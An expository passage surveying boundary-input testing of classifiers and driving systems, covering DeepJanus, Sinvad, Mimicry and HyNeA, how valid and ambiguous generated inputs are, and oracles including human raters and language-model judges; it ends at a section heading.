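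The trees in the ML-BSA experiments had at most 2⁷ = 128 leaves each. Dobslaw and Feldt could therefore have listed every boundary by reading the trees, then checked how many of those boundaries their pairs reached.

A complete list can still be too long to inspect. A tree can only approximate a sloping or curved boundary with a staircase of small boxes, and *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019) notes that small leaves almost always occur near class boundaries. The lender's rule about score and debt would become dozens of small steps that all belong to the same rule. The tester would do better to check a few well-spaced pairs along the staircase, which a diversity rule like ML-BSA's can choose.

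Many tabular models combine the outputs of hundreds of trees. Every change of output still happens at a threshold in one of the trees, so the tester can use the thresholds as a list of values to try. But whether the output changes at a given threshold depends on the other features, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Finding the nearest change exactly is NP-complete for such models, so no known method is fast in every case. For large ensembles, testers usually have to go back to running the model.

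## Generating boundary inputs for image classifiers and a driving system

Images are stored as numbers, so the searches for tabular data could in principle run on them too. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values, and a colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072. But most of the boundary pairs such a search finds are of little use to a tester, so researchers have built tools that vary features a person would recognise, such as the curve of a pen stroke or a bend in a road.

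### Why small pixel changes reveal little

A tester who bisects between a 4 and a 7 by averaging their pixels gets a faint 4 on top of a faint 7, which nobody would write. Searching outwards from random pixels gives even less realistic images. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) reports a search that adjusted an image until a classifier's internal activity differed from its activity in training by a chosen amount. When the search changed raw pixels, it reached the target with an image that looked like static. A search restricted to digit-like images came about as close to the target, and its result looked like a digit.

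Small steps away from a real photograph have the opposite problem, because the result looks the same as the original. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started with 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that their classifiers classified correctly. For each one, they looked for the smallest change that altered the output, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on. The changes became noticeable only after about the 50th with an ordinary network, and at about the 20th with a network trained to resist such changes.

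A pixel search can therefore find a boundary pair close to almost any photograph. The classifier fails on the altered photograph, since people still see the same object, and this failure matters if an attacker might make the change. But Kang and colleagues point out that such a precise change is unlikely in practice, and that it is unclear what a developer should do about it.

### Digits as curves and roads as splines

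DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella's tool for finding pass-fail boundaries, creates new inputs by changing a description of an existing one. For a digit, the description consists of Bézier curves, smooth curves controlled by a few points. DeepJanus moves one point slightly, redraws the digit in 28 × 28 pixels and runs the classifier. The strokes stay smooth, so a slightly changed digit still looks like handwriting.

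The second system is a simulated car that steers using a neural network and a camera. DeepJanus draws a smooth curve, called a spline, through a series of control points, and the simulator turns it into a two-lane road. The car drives along the road in clear weather and fails if its centre leaves the lane. DeepJanus rejects any road that crosses itself or doesn't fit inside a fixed square.

Each candidate in the search is a pair of inputs. DeepJanus starts with two copies of an input that the system handles correctly and alters one of them. Two objectives then guide the search. The first is closeness to the pass-fail boundary. For each input m, DeepJanus calculates a margin, eval(m), which is positive if the system succeeds and negative if it fails. For a digit, the margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. For a road, it is the smallest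 distance between the car's centre and the edge of the lane during the drive. For a pair m₁ and m₂, DeepJanus minimises

f₂ = eval(m₁) × eval(m₂) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise.

For example, suppose a classifier gives one drawing of a 5 a probability of 0.7 for "5" and 0.2 for "6", so the margin is 0.5. The second drawing gets 0.5 and 0.4, a margin of 0.1. The product of the margins is 0.05. If a further change to the second drawing reverses its two probabilities, its margin becomes −0.1. The classifier now gets one drawing right and the other wrong, so f₂ drops to −1, the best possible score.

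The other objective keeps the two inputs similar while spreading the pairs out:

f₁ = (distance to the nearest saved pair) − k × (distance between m₁ and m₂).

DeepJanus maximises this score, where the tester chooses the weight k. When a new pair is very close to a saved one, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose members are more similar.

The two systems need different oracles. A car should stay in its lane on any valid road, so the simulator can detect a failure and the tester only has to check that the road is valid. For digits, DeepJanus keeps the original label after changing the image, and that label may no longer be correct, so a person has to check the results.

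### When invalid boundary inputs are good news

Riccio and Tonella trained a better and a worse version of each system. The digit classifiers were 99.1% and 84.3% accurate on ordinary test images. The worse driving model was trained on a single wavy road, and the better one on that road and 30 varied roads.

People then looked at misclassified digits from the boundary pairs and said which digit they saw. For the roads, the researchers applied American highway guidelines, which require a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

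| System | Boundary inputs checked | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, better classifier | 90 | 69 | 77% |
| Digits, worse classifier | 90 | 82 | 91% |
| Driving, better model | 142 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Driving, worse model | 229 | 56 | 24% |

A digit counts as valid here if the person recognised it as the digit DeepJanus started from. Every valid input in the table is a real failure.

A low share of valid inputs is a good sign because failures outside the validity domain don't count against a system. No car can stay in its lane if the bends are tight enough. The better driving model nearly always stayed in its lane on roads that met the design rule, and the one valid road on which it failed met the rule by less than half a foot. As Riccio and Tonella note, ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, asks developers to identify unsafe situations and show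 that they are sufficiently implausible.

People could still read most of the drawings of digits that the better classifier got wrong, but they were less sure of their answers than they were for the worse classifier's errors. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence in the digits they recognised was 0.46 for the better classifier and 1.52 for the worse one. Only one person judged each drawing.

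A set of mostly invalid boundary inputs can also result from a bad search. A tool that ruined every image would produce only invalid inputs, however poor the model. A bad search does not explain the road results, because the same search found 56 valid failures in the worse driving model. A tester with only one model could run the same check by training a deliberately weak version. Even then, the result applies only to the features that the search varied. DeepJanus changed the shape of the road, so the experiment did not test the effect of fog or worn lane markings.

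The researchers also compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, which alters pixels directly. They measured the average distance between the misclassified digits and a standard printed digit. With DeepJanus, the distance was 10.60 for the better classifier and 10.33 for the worse one, a small but statistically significant difference. The distances with DLFuzz, 9.89 and 9.98, did not differ significantly, even though the worse classifier made about 18 times as many mistakes on ordinary test images. The distance to a pixel-level boundary was therefore a poor guide to these classifiers' accuracy.

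### Searching inside an image generator

A neural network can learn what realistic images look like, which offers an alternative for subjects such as sharks, where no known short list of control points describes every photograph. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. A small change to the latent vector can alter a shape, texture or colour across the whole image, and the result usually still resembles the generator's training images.

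#### Sinvad

Kang and colleagues built Sinvad, a tool that uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a pair of networks: one compresses an image into a latent vector, and the other turns the vector back into an image. Sinvad compresses a real image, adds random noise to the vector and keeps the variations that change the classifier's output, favouring those closest to the original vector. One result was a drawing that could be either a 4 or a 9.

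To check whether these images were near the learned boundary, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the classifier and measured how much its predictions varied. On MNIST, the variation was 0.75 for Sinvad's images and 0.14 for ordinary test images. The difference shows that the classifier was less stable on Sinvad's images, but not that it misclassified them.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that such a search can reveal a fault. They swapped some of the 0 and 1 labels in the training data, then counted how often Sinvad could change an image of one digit so that the classifier labelled it as the other. This success rate rose quickly as they swapped more labels, while the error rate on the ordinary test set barely changed until they had swapped a large share.

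#### Mimicry

Sinvad and DeepJanus accept a change in the model's prediction to any other class. Mimicry, the tool in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, targets the class to which the classifier already assigns the second-highest probability. It uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN's latent vector has several layers. In one version, the first three mainly control overall shape, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour.

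Mimicry works in five steps:

1. It generates an image of a chosen class, such as a 5, and checks that the classifier agrees.
2. It finds the second most likely class, for example 6.
3. It generates a latent vector for a 6.
4. It mixes the two vectors with a separate weight for each layer. If w₀ is the vector for the 5 and w₁ the vector for the 6, each layer of the mixture is κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the classifier's two probabilities as equal as possible, while also favouring weights unlike those it has already tried.

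Mimicry minimises |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ is the probability of the original class and p₂ is that of its rival. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 score 0.89, while 0.48 and 0.46 score 0.02. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so Mimicry searches for the boundary the model has learned. The final image may fall on either side of that boundary.

The researchers allowed 15,000 runs of the classifier for each boundary image. With only one mixing weight, bisection could locate a change of output to within 1/16,000 of the weight's range in 14 runs. Mimicry needs many more runs because it adjusts every layer separately and searches for varied mixtures with nearly equal probabilities.

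On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original class fell out of the classifier's top two predictions for only 7% of Mimicry's images, compared with 59% of Sinvad's. However, Sinvad stops early when it makes no progress, so it used little of its allowance on the harder datasets.

### What people saw in the images

The researchers showed people ten images from each tool for each dataset and asked which classes they recognised. About 20 people gave usable answers for each dataset. "Validity" is the share of answers that named any class in the dataset, and "label kept" is the share that named the original class. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs.

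| Dataset | Mimicry: validity | Mimicry: label kept | Sinvad: validity | Sinvad: label kept | DeepJanus: validity | DeepJanus: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.460 | 0.790 | 0.360 | 0.830 | 0.690 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.944 | 0.417 | 0.757 | 0.272 | 0.816 | 0.266 |
| SVHN | 0.865 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.134 | 0.790 | 0.328 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.803 | 0.470 | 0.589 | 0.255 | – | – |
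| ImageNet | 0.711 | 0.188 | 0.707 | 0.243 | – | – |

DeepJanus has no results for the last two datasets because no suitable description of their photographs exists. Mimicry's validity fell steadily from 0.965 on MNIST to 0.711 on ImageNet. The share of inputs that kept the original label fell from 0.460 to 0.188, although it rose again on CIFAR-10.

Suppose Mimicry starts from a 5, mixes in some of a 6, and the classifier outputs 6. If people still see a 5, the classifier has failed. If people see a 6, the classifier is right and Mimicry has generated a 6. If people see no digit, the image is outside the validity domain. Some images may be ambiguous, with no single correct answer. High validity therefore shows only that people can judge the images. An output that differs from the original label counts as a failure under that label only if the label still applies.

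People named a digit in nearly every answer for Mimicry's MNIST images, but it was the original digit less than half the time. DeepJanus kept the original label more often (0.690), so it may be better for a tester who wants digits that the classifier misreads, even though Mimicry gets closer to equal probabilities. A tester who uses Mimicry should record both what people see and what the classifier outputs. If an image made from a 5 looks like a 6 to people and the classifier still outputs 5, a count based on the original label would miss that failure.

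The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. Only 0.252 of the answers named either the original class or its rival, so many people must have named some other class. The ten classes included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, which many people would struggle to tell apart even in real photographs. Sinvad's slightly higher score for keeping the label is not much of an advantage, because Sinvad mostly blurred the original photograph, which left the animal recognisable but hardly created a new test.

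### Newer image generators

#### Comparing three kinds of generator

Sinvad and Mimicry differ in their generators and their search methods. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the generator by running the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. The search used the same margin between classes as DeepJanus and changed the latent vector until the classifier made a mistake.

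The researchers generated 100 starting images for each combination and used those that the classifier labelled correctly. Two assessors from a pool of 364 then judged each misclassified image. The table shows how many of the misclassified images were valid and kept their label when the search took larger steps.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
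| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Counting misclassifications alone would be misleading. On SVHN, the diffusion model produced the most misclassified images but the fewest real failures, while on the photographs it produced the most real failures. Checking validity isn't enough either, because a recognisable image may no longer show the intended object. People recognised an object in 71 of the GAN's 85 teddy bear images but still saw a teddy bear in only 23.

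Smaller steps didn't solve the problem. With the diffusion model on MNIST, they produced 44 misclassified images, of which 20 were valid and only six kept their label.

#### Making Mimicry's images more realistic

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) pulled Mimicry's latent vectors towards the average vector w̄. The adjusted vector is w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), so ψ = 1 changes nothing and a smaller ψ gives a more typical image. They then used binary search on a single mixing weight to find the smallest value that changed the output.

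People accepted 11 of the 25 final MNIST images with no adjustment, 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, and 17 of 25 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the share they accepted rose from 52% to 68% at ψ = 0.6. But the accepted MNIST images were less varied at ψ = 0.6, so the search may miss failures on unusual handwriting.

A version that chose ψ separately for each starting vector needed 161 starting vectors to produce 15 accepted MNIST images, compared with 455 to produce 20 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. Only two people judged the images. They saw the original class name and answered yes or no to whether the image was a valid example of it. This tests whether the label still applies, but agreeing with a given label is easier than choosing among ten digits, so the 80% is not directly comparable with Mimicry's earlier 0.460.

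#### Steering a diffusion model

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a method that tries to generate images that a classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class. HyNeA attaches a second network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network for each test image. The adjustments use gradients, which show how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the classifier's output. HyNeA pushes the output towards the wrong class while penalising visible changes to the image, and it stops at the first misclassification.

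On ImageNet, HyNeA needed an average of 17 to 25 classifier runs per image, depending on the classifier. Mimicry needed about 2,500, and the diffusion search from Maryam and colleagues needed about 280 to 700. HyNeA took 64 to 98 seconds and Mimicry took 109 to 121. The difference in time was much smaller than the difference in runs because calculating gradients through a diffusion model is slow.

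| Method | Label kept | Realism, from 0 to 1 | People unsure about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 0.787 | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 0.287 | 0.388 | 7.5% |
| Diffusion search | 0.463 | 0.438 | 7.5% |

These ratings strongly favour HyNeA, but they come from only 20 people, and the diffusion search covered two of the ten classes. Weissl and colleagues also replaced Mimicry's confidence-balance objective with their own and limited Mimicry to 2,700 runs. The comparison is therefore good evidence that HyNeA finds realistic misclassifications, but weaker evidence of how well Mimicry finds inputs with equal class probabilities, which is what it was designed to do.

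#### Generated road scenes

Weissl and colleagues also tested YOLOv8, a network that finds and names objects in an image, on generated street scenes. They used HyNeA to try to make YOLOv8 misidentify a chosen type of object. HyNeA changed all of the detections the researchers checked, using about six runs of the detector per scene. The diffusion search changed 72% and used about 232 runs. Each method produced 50 scenes. The human study covered only ImageNet, so nobody confirmed that the objects in these scenes were still recognisable.

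A missed object in one picture may not lead to a crash, because the car might detect the object in the next frame or might not need to react to it. DeepJanus tests the whole drive, so a failure means the car left its lane in the simulator. However, its roads are much plainer than HyNeA's street scenes. A tester could use a generator to find scenes where the detector misses an object, then recreate them in a simulator to see whether the car drives safely.

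### Choosing what the search should change

The input representation determines which failures a search can reach and how much work the tester has to do beforehand. Maryam and colleagues measured the times for the three generators on a single graphics card.

| What the search changes | What the tester needs | Preparation time | Time to make one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | an existing image | none | negligible |
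| Control points | a description of the input and a program to draw or simulate it | human design work | depends on the program |
| VAE latent vector | a trained VAE | 6 minutes for MNIST, 42 hours for ImageNet | 0.3 to 12 milliseconds |
| GAN latent vector | a trained GAN | 9 minutes for MNIST, 15 days for ImageNet | 0.7 to 21 milliseconds |
| Diffusion latent vector | an existing diffusion model, adapted to the task | 7 hours for MNIST, 30 minutes for ImageNet | 1 to 2 seconds |

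The diffusion model's ImageNet time is short because the researchers adapted it to only two classes. Its slow image generation matters more in a long search. At 25 images per round, running all 250 allowed rounds would take more than three hours for one starting image. The pizza search usually succeeded after about 13 rounds, or roughly ten minutes.

Simulated driving takes a lot of computing time for a different reason, since every test is a complete drive. Riccio and Tonella used 12 pairs and 100 rounds for roads, compared with 100 pairs and 4,000 rounds for digits.

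The choice of method also depends on the tester's access to the model. HyNeA needs gradients, so it won't work on a classifier that a company offers only as an online service. DeepJanus and Mimicry need the classifier's probabilities but not its internal workings. If the service returns only the class name, a tester can still bisect between two latent vectors.

Control points have a big advantage where a good description of the input already exists, because a program can check validity. For example, it can measure the tightest bend on thousands of roads and discard the roads that bend too sharply. A generated photograph usually has to be checked by a person. Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for each survey of 23 images, so checking a few hundred images is affordable, but checking Mimicry's 15,000 attempts per boundary image would not be. People can therefore check only the final images,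 and their judgments cannot guide the search.

Control points also let the tester include cases that are missing from the training data, such as a bend sharper than any in that data. Mimicry's generators learned from the same images as the classifiers they tested, and Maryam and colleagues also used the classifier's training set. If those images contain no 7s with a bar through the stem, the classifier may misclassify such 7s, and the generator is unlikely to generate one.

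## Judging whether a boundary input is a failure

A boundary pair doesn't show whether the output should change there or, if not, which output is wrong. A tester can find out by asking four questions in order:

1. Is each input valid? If people can't give an input any of the labels in the task, it lies outside the validity domain, and the tester can set it aside.
2. Does each input have one correct answer? Several people should answer separately, without seeing the model's output, and "unsure" should be one of the choices. If they split, the input is ambiguous.
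3. Which output is wrong? The tester compares the correct answer for each input with the model's output. If both inputs have the same correct answer, at least one output must be wrong. If the correct answers differ, both outputs may be right.
4. Does the error matter? That depends on how often such inputs occur, what a mistake costs, and whether a later check would catch it.

Suppose a search on a handwritten digit classifier returns three pairs of drawings. In each pair, the classifier labels the first drawing 5 and the second 6. Ten people look at every drawing.

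| Pair | Difference between the drawings | What people see in the first | What people see in the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a longer stroke closes the loop | 5 (all ten) | 6 (all ten) | both outputs are right |
| B | the second is more slanted | 5 (all ten) | 5 (all ten) | the second output is wrong |
| C | a tiny shift in a nearly closed loop | 5 (six), 6 (four) | 5 (six), 6 (four) | ambiguous |

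A tool that kept the original label after altering a 5 would wrongly report the second drawing in pair A as a failure. Pair B is a real failure. It matters a lot if the classifier reads the amounts on cheques and nobody checks them, but much less if a second program compares each amount with the words written below it. In pair C, the difference between the outputs does not by itself make either one a failure.

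Two people are too few to recognise pair C as ambiguous. If each person has a 60% chance of seeing a 5, two people will agree 52% of the time, while five people will all agree only 9% of the time.

### Invalid inputs from test generators

The first three questions rule out many of the inputs that automatic tools report as failures. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares five tools that alter an image until a classifier's output no longer matches the original label. They are Sinvad, DeepJanus, DLFuzz, DeepXplore (which brightens the image or covers parts of it) and Feature Perturbations (which alters the output of an image generator's early layers).

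Each tool produced 100 images from 5s in MNIST and 100 from 5s in SVHN. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 from pizzas in ImageNet. The researchers recruited 220 people online, showed each image to two of them, and discarded images when the two disagreed about validity. In the table, the first figure is the share of the remaining images that people found valid. The second is the share of valid images that still showed the original digit or a pizza.

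| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

Sinvad reported 100 misclassified images of house numbers. The two assessors agreed on the validity of 74 and judged 67 of them valid, but only about six still showed a 5. DLFuzz has the best validity figures because it barely changes the image, but for the same reason it creates little that is new.

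Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains a VAE on the classifier's training images and rejects any image the VAE reconstructs badly. The validators' decisions matched human judgments on 78% of images on average. However, the published counts imply that accepting every image would have matched about 88%, because people judged most of the images valid.

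On MNIST, both validators accepted all 19 images that people rejected, and DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 recognisable digits that DLFuzz generated. Riccio and Tonella attribute these disagreements to the validators measuring resemblance to the training data, whereas people judge whether they can recognise the object.

A validator can instead learn from people's judgments. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DeepNaqqal*, trained one on the human labels from Riccio and Tonella's study. On all three datasets, it agreed with people more often than six other validators, some of them language models, and its accuracy was up to 14% higher than that of the best of the six. But it outputs only "valid" or "invalid", so a tester can't learn from it that a 5 has turned into a readable 1.

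For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), Ghobari, Amini and colleagues worked with a company that adds artificial snow to photographs of South Korean power-grid equipment to test whether its fault detector would work in Canada. Some of the resulting images are complete white-outs in which even an expert couldn't see a fault. The researchers' validator compares each altered photograph with the original on 13 measures, passes a sample of the uncertain cases to a person, and learns from the answers. Its average accuracy was 97% on the company's images and a public dataset.

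### Inputs with more than one correct answer

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) gives a definition for the second question. Let P(c | x) be the probability that input x truly belongs to class c, regardless of what any classifier predicts. The input is truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class. In pair C, the ten answers suggest that the drawing has a probability of about 0.6 for 5 and 0.4 for 6.

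Being ambiguous is therefore different from being near a learned boundary. If a band of ambiguous drawings separates the clear 5s from the clear 6s, a good classifier's boundary should run through that band. Where the boundary lies outside the band, the classifier misreads the clear drawings between the boundary and the band. A boundary pair that everyone finds easy to read is a sign that the boundary is misplaced.

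Ambiguous images are too rare in ordinary test sets to test this properly. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was least certain, and found only 18 that looked ambiguous to them. They built AmbiGuess to make more:

1. For each pair of classes, such as 0 and 7, AmbiGuess trains an autoencoder, a relative of the VAE, on those two classes only, so a path from 0 to 7 can't pass through a 4.
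2. A second network, the discriminator, pushes the two classes into separate clusters of latent vectors, with a gap between them.
3. AmbiGuess picks vectors from the gap, favouring places where a small step changes the image a lot, and turns them into images.
4. The discriminator estimates the probability of each class. For the test set, AmbiGuess keeps an image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

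Classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits chose the more probable class for 53% of the ambiguous test images. For 95% of these images, their top two classes were the two that AmbiGuess had combined. Classifiers trained on ordinary digits alone identified both classes for 32%, so part of the success comes from learning AmbiGuess's style of image. Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 images from each dataset, but no independent group confirmed that people find them ambiguous. Many of the clothing images overlay two items, such as a shoe and a bag.

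They then compared 16 detectors meant to warn when a classifier may be wrong. The table shows the results for three of them on MNIST. Each figure is the probability that a detector gives a higher warning score to a randomly chosen problem image than to a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Deliberately altered to fool the classifier | Corrupted | Not a digit |
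|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the classifier's probabilities | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Unusual activity inside the classifier (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Detectors based on the classifier's probabilities were the best at recognising ambiguity, and detectors based on unfamiliarity were usually better at recognising other problems. A system that has to catch every kind of problem needs both types of detector.

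The best detector of ambiguity is of little use for sorting boundary pairs. At a boundary between two classes, a neural network gives both classes almost the same probability, whether the drawing is ambiguous or the boundary is in the wrong place, so pairs B and C could produce identical warnings.

### When an ambiguous input is still useful

An ambiguous input can have a correct outcome even if it has no single correct label. If the cheque reader can pass a digit to a clerk, it should do so for both drawings in pair C. A confident 5 or 6 would then be a failure.

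The right response depends on why the system is uncertain. Weiss and colleagues use the example of a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the program is uncertain because of an unfamiliar implant, a doctor can label the image correctly. If the image doesn't contain enough information, the program should report a probability so that the patient can decide whether to have more tests. If someone uploads the wrong kind of image, the program should refuse to answer. A doctor who sees only the same unclear image can't supply the missing information, so deferring to a person helps most when that person can order another scan or ask a question.

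A system that must always answer can still be overconfident. If six people in ten read a digit as a 5 and four read it as a 6, a probability of 0.99 for 6 is hard to defend. But the tester shouldn't require exactly 0.4, because a 6–4 split among ten people is compatible with a true share of 5 readings anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Ambiguity can also expose a missing rule. For example, staff may disagree about how the shop's refund policy counts a day. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that forcing a language model to choose a label hides such cases, even though researchers often improve their categories by arguing about them.

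### Choosing an oracle

The second and third questions require an oracle. Every affordable oracle is less reliable near a boundary, which is where the tester needs it.

#### People

People disagree most when the evidence is weak. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors agreed about validity for 93% to 99% of each tool's MNIST images, but for only 68% to 76% of the blurrier house numbers. Experts also disagree. *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, found that the highest and lowest marks reviewers gave the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average.

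In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) altered images and instructions until models failed to locate objects. Only 60% to 76% of human assessments rated the altered inputs as understandable enough for the task, yet people still located the objects more accurately than the models did. A tester should therefore ask people to do the task as well as rate how understandable the input is.

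#### Other models

A stronger model can judge a weaker one, but its own boundaries can also be wrong. Suppose the correct lending threshold is 600, the first model approves from 612, and a second model approves every score from 605 up. Comparing the two exposes the first model's error in refusing 611. The comparison misses the error at 602, where both models refuse, and the errors in the fraud band from 750 to 760, where both approve.

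Larger models still fail on generated inputs. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) changed images and wording together to test models that answer questions about images. On one question-answering task, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL failed on about 250 of every 1,000 combinations, and the 32-billion-parameter version failed on 176. These counts include only cases where the model handled each change when it was made alone.

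Even if the tester doesn't know which model is better, disagreement between them can identify inputs worth checking. But both answers can be reasonable when an input is ambiguous, and models that agree may be making the same mistake. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, model judges were consistent with one another, but their scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the human average.

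#### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing needs a rule, called a metamorphic relation, about how outputs should change together. For the lending model, one such rule is that raising an applicant's score, with everything else unchanged, should never turn an approval into a refusal.

The model approves 679 and refuses 680, which breaks this rule, so the rule detects the stray refusal. It doesn't detect the misplaced threshold, because the change from refusal at 611 to approval at 612 is in the right direction. The rule also gives the wrong result at the fraud band, where a correct model would approve 749 and refuse 750. That would break the rule, but the faulty model satisfies it by approving both.

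Most metamorphic relations for images and text require the answer to stay the same after a harmless change. But near an intended boundary, a change that looks harmless may alter the correct answer. Duan and colleagues filtered out changes that seemed likely to do so, then collected 148,314 outputs that no longer matched the original answer. A judge model confirmed 81.7% of them as failures. In 14.8% of cases, the correct answer had changed.

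Two changes that each preserve the correct answer can alter it when combined. This happened in 8.3% of the mismatches where both image and text had changed. The tester therefore has to check the final input as well as each step.

How often altered images keep their original labels varies with the task. For *DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that alters photographs, human reviewers found that only one of 300 ImageNet images no longer matched its label. In the driving scenes, pedestrians were still present after the change in 84.6% of cases, but that figure comes from only about a dozen images.

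#### Language-model judges

A language-model judge reads the input and the output and decides whether the output is acceptable. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 86.7% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. A judge can have a high average like this and still do poorly near a boundary. If a judge is right on 95% of clear cases and 50% of borderline ones, and one case in ten is borderline, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. On a set of only boundary inputs, its accuracy could fall to 50%.

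Recent studies have found several ways in which judges go wrong on difficult cases:

- A judge may be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), it rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and made the opposite mistake in 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were correct but lacked detail.
- It may be too lenient. The judge in *ImagenWorld* (2026) matched people's overall ratings of generated images well, but gave too little weight to flaws such as unreadable text.
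- It may work on one kind of answer only. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini met the standard for replacing a human expert on answers written by people, but not on answers written by language models.
- Irrelevant material may change its verdict. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, used 200 sentences built around phrases with both a literal and a figurative reading. Adding a picture changed some labels, even though the instructions said to judge the sentence alone. When two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of those labels moved towards the reading in the picture.

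Letting the judge say "unsure" helps. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions that three human annotators disagreed on. Without that option, a judge's consistency can be misleading. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that model judges tend to agree more than people do on contested subjects such as hate speech, and that this agreement can hide real differences of opinion.

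Duan and colleagues use Llama 4 Maverick as a judge. It receives the original input with its known answer and first decides whether that answer still applies to the changed input. It does this before seeing the tested model's output, so the output can't influence the decision. In a separate request, it then decides whether the output is correct. It can abstain from either decision. Human reviewers agreed with 89% to 95% of the failures reported by the main version of the method, depending on the task. The judge's mistakes included missing a change in the correct answer, which is the error to expect near an intended boundary.

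### Explanations of boundary pairs

A human oracle may not understand why a boundary pair is interesting. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to explain 20 boundary pairs from four ordinary functions: an email checker and the bytecount, date and BMI programs. One pair was the valid address "a.b@example.com" and the same address with two dots in a row, which is invalid. GPT-4.1 received the pair and a description of the function, but no source code, and had to keep each explanation within 150 characters.

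The participants were 14 software practitioners and 13 researchers, with a median of ten years' experience. They didn't know that a language model had written the explanations. On a five-point scale, the average ratings were 3.8 for correctness and 3.7 for clarity, completeness and usefulness. Overall, 63.5% of ratings were positive and 17% were negative. Ten participants said they would consider a testing tool with such explanations, two said they wouldn't, and the others who answered said "maybe".

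One of GPT-4.1's explanations was false. For a change from the year 199 to the year 200, it wrote that the year in the output grew from three digits to four, but both outputs, "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05", have four-digit years. Participants gave this explanation a median rating of 2 for usefulness and 3, the neutral option, for correctness. The outputs were on the same screen, so some participants evidently did not check the explanation against them.

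Participants wanted explanations that describe the valid side before the invalid one, give more examples around the boundary, and link to a standard or specification. They also wanted more detail for beginners and less for experts. Akbarova and colleagues derived seven requirements from the survey and six interviews. These also include stating any assumptions, letting testers question the explanation, and showing it inside the tools they already use. One interviewee worried that testers might look only at what the tool explains and stop drawing their own conclusions.

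The study measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether the explanations helped them judge the pairs more accurately. A link to the email standard gives a tester something to check the program against. A learned boundary may have no such document, and a fluent explanation could make a mistake look deliberate. A tester told that the lender's model "requires a score of at least 612" might accept the rule without asking why the threshold isn't 600.

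## Whether failures concentrate near the learned boundary

Boundary tests did well on Reid's avionics code, but on a trained model they are worth the effort only if the model fails unusually often near its boundaries. Classifiers usually do, since their least confident outputs are wrong far more often than the rest. But most failures can still occur away from the boundaries, because most inputs lie there.

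### What calibration implies

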